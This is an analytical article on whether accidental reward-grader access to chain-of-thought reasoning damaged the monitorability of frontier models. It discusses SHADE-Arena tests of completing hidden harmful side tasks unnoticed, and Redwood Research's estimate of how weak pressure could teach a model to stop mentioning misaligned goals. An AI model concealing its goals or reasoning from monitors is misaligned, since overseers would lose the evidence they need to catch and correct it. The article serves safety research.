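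Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several real reinforcement learning pipelines. A developer could in principle use measurements like these to distinguish a change caused by exposed reasoning from one that the outcome reward would have caused anyway.

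### Tracking monitorability during training

Besides examining the reward, a developer can examine the model by scoring its monitorability at several points in training and looking for a drop during the affected stages.

OpenAI used the score from Guan and colleagues and found that it stayed fairly constant over those stages. It also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and again saw no effect on the score. It didn't rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so there is no second run to compare with that model's flat score. OpenAI has added results from its full set of monitorability evaluations to the system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Outsiders can use these results to compare the affected model with its predecessors, though the models differ in many other ways.

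Anthropic found evidence to the contrary. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. On a second, unpublished test of the same kind, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

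In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the leak had substantially damaged monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The August estimates of how often the reward had access to the reasoning, 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview, loosely fit that explanation. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable, and capability alone could make a model better at keeping secrets. Separating the effect of the leak from that of capability would require training a comparable model without the leak.

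An easier test might be to compare different tasks within one model. A reader of Redwood Research's post on Anthropic wondered whether Mythos Preview's control over its reasoning differs between software engineering and the three kinds of task where the leak occurred. A difference would suggest that the leak had an effect, especially if models with less leakage didn't show it. Finding no difference would prove little, because a habit learned in office tasks can spread to programming.

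In another test, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. It therefore wasn't relying on hidden meanings in its exact choice of words, at least in mathematics. The test can't detect a thought that the model left out of its written reasoning.

### Why Google saw an effect and OpenAI didn't

Google's results are consistent with OpenAI's because the rewards put very different pressure on the reasoning. Google penalized shortcuts, and the model took them throughout the run, so the penalty could apply whenever its reasoning revealed one. This put the CoT reward in direct conflict with the outcome reward. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning, but as far as anyone could measure, their scores mostly didn't depend on it, and the affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI's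 earlier penalty on three topics also rarely applied.

The companies also measured different things. Google counted hacking-related words and silent hacks, which its penalty would be expected to change. OpenAI used a broad score covering many kinds of behaviour. A change confined to one rare kind of sentence could clearly affect a count of those sentences but hardly move a broad score.

After Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run. The words are therefore unlikely to have disappeared simply because training makes reasoning terser. The comparison covers only two small runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but its direction agrees with what Baker and colleagues found when they deliberately built in the pressure.

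### When a dependence is too small to detect

The size of frontier training runs makes OpenAI's reassuring results harder to interpret. OpenAI's comparison of graders puts an upper limit on how much the reasoning affected the reward, but Redwood Research argues that an effect below that limit could still do serious damage if the model trains on enough attempts.

Its estimate assumes that weak pressure adds up in a straight line. Let $\rho$ be the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward, divided by the standard deviation of the whole reward. Training on $N$ attempts then changes the reasoning about as much as training on

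$$N_{\text{eff}} = \rho N$$

attempts whose rewards differ only because of their reasoning. With $\rho = 10^{-4}$, a run of 100 million attempts would do as much to the reasoning as 10,000 attempts graded on nothing else.

The reason is visible in the update rule. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each attempt changes the weights by an amount proportional to its advantage $A_i$ multiplied by $g_i$, the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely. Splitting the advantage into a part from the outcome and a part from the reasoning, each scaled to the same spread, gives

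$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{\text{out}} g_i \;+\; \eta\,\rho\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{\text{CoT}} g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second sum is what training on the reasoning alone would produce, multiplied by $\rho$. If the grader keeps pushing in the same direction, the sum grows in proportion to $N$.

Halving $\rho$ halves the damage but quadruples the number of regraded attempts a developer needs to notice the dependence. A test on a few thousand attempts can therefore easily miss a pressure that acts over many millions.

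Redwood expects the straight-line rule to hold for simple policy gradients with a small learning rate, and knows of no strong evidence against it. Real algorithms may depart from it in either direction. When a group's outcomes tie, dividing by the standard deviation makes the raw value of $\rho$ badly understate the pressure, so a developer should measure the effect on advantages as well as on rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues found that models resist pressure to hide their reasoning until that pressure becomes heavy, which suggests that weak pressure may sometimes have a less than proportional effect.

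To show what could go wrong, Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking, misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts. In this scenario, the grader gave those attempts a worse reward and treated all others as if it couldn't see the reasoning. Over the run, the model would learn to stop mentioning the goals, but its reasoning wouldn't change in any other important way. The monitorability score would therefore stay constant, and the comparison of graders would be too coarse to detect a disagreement in one attempt out of 1,000.

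The review gives the share of all attempts affected as $1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, but the correct product is $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, or 15 attempts in a million. The figure of $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ is correct for another case in the review, in which reading the reasoning changes 1% of the affected grader's verdicts.

The correction weakens the example but does not refute it. Redwood supposes that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The imagined disclosures would then account for 150 million tokens, rather than the 1.5 billion implied by the printed figure. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, there would be 15,000 penalised disclosures instead of 150,000. One DeepSeek-R1 training step used 512 attempts, so 15,000 would fill about 30 steps of that size and 150,000 about 300.

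Redwood also argues that even when scaled by $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, the run could include more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. For the rare disclosures, the scaled-down amount is ten times smaller, so it is less clear that it exceeds the amount in published studies. Still, 15,000 penalties against the same sentence could be enough to remove it, particularly if the model doesn't need the sentence to do its tasks.

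Redwood's other example is a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but in 1% of cases shifts its score by one point out of ten. This would be harder to spot by reading traces, because no single alarming sentence causes it. But Redwood expects that the monitorability score would probably have dropped if such an effect had seriously damaged monitorability.

### The evidence that OpenAI's accident did little harm

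The comparison of graders and the constant monitorability score make it unlikely that access to the reasoning greatly changed the graders' scores, which was plausible before OpenAI's investigation. Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence that the training did no important damage. It estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

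OpenAI also ran several experiments in which graders deliberately put pressure on some property of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and measured whether the property changed. The pressure generally wasn't enough to change it. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to pressure than the training of any affected released model had, so they address the worry that earlier research was too small to be relevant. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties OpenAI chose, but cautions that different properties may respond at different speeds and that none of those mentioned resembles a rare admission of misaligned goals. It asked OpenAI to run versions aimed at such admissions.

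The imagined scenario also requires OpenAI to have missed something conspicuous. If 0.1% of affected attempts had mentioned power-seeking goals, OpenAI would have had many chances to notice, either through staff reading the traces or through the models it uses to search for anomalies. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. A less alarming kind of remark could more easily have disappeared unnoticed.

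Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other concerning thoughts at roughly 3%. Even if it did, a monitor might still catch a dangerous plan, because a model that has learned not to mention its goals in ordinary tasks may still have to write out its plan when it attempts something complicated and damaging. Redwood therefore expects the main harm to be the loss of evidence about the model's goals. Researchers might miss a warning that would have led them to investigate, and later models trained on this one's outputs might inherit the problem.

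The reassurance this evidence offers depends partly on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI didn't disclose how much reinforcement learning it had used, the figure an outsider most needs to apply the straight-line estimate, because that information is commercially sensitive. It did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood judged that the analysis looks very reasonable assuming the missing information supports OpenAI's conclusion, and somewhat weaker based only on the evidence provided. Redwood didn't think the analysis would be at all convincing to a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people.
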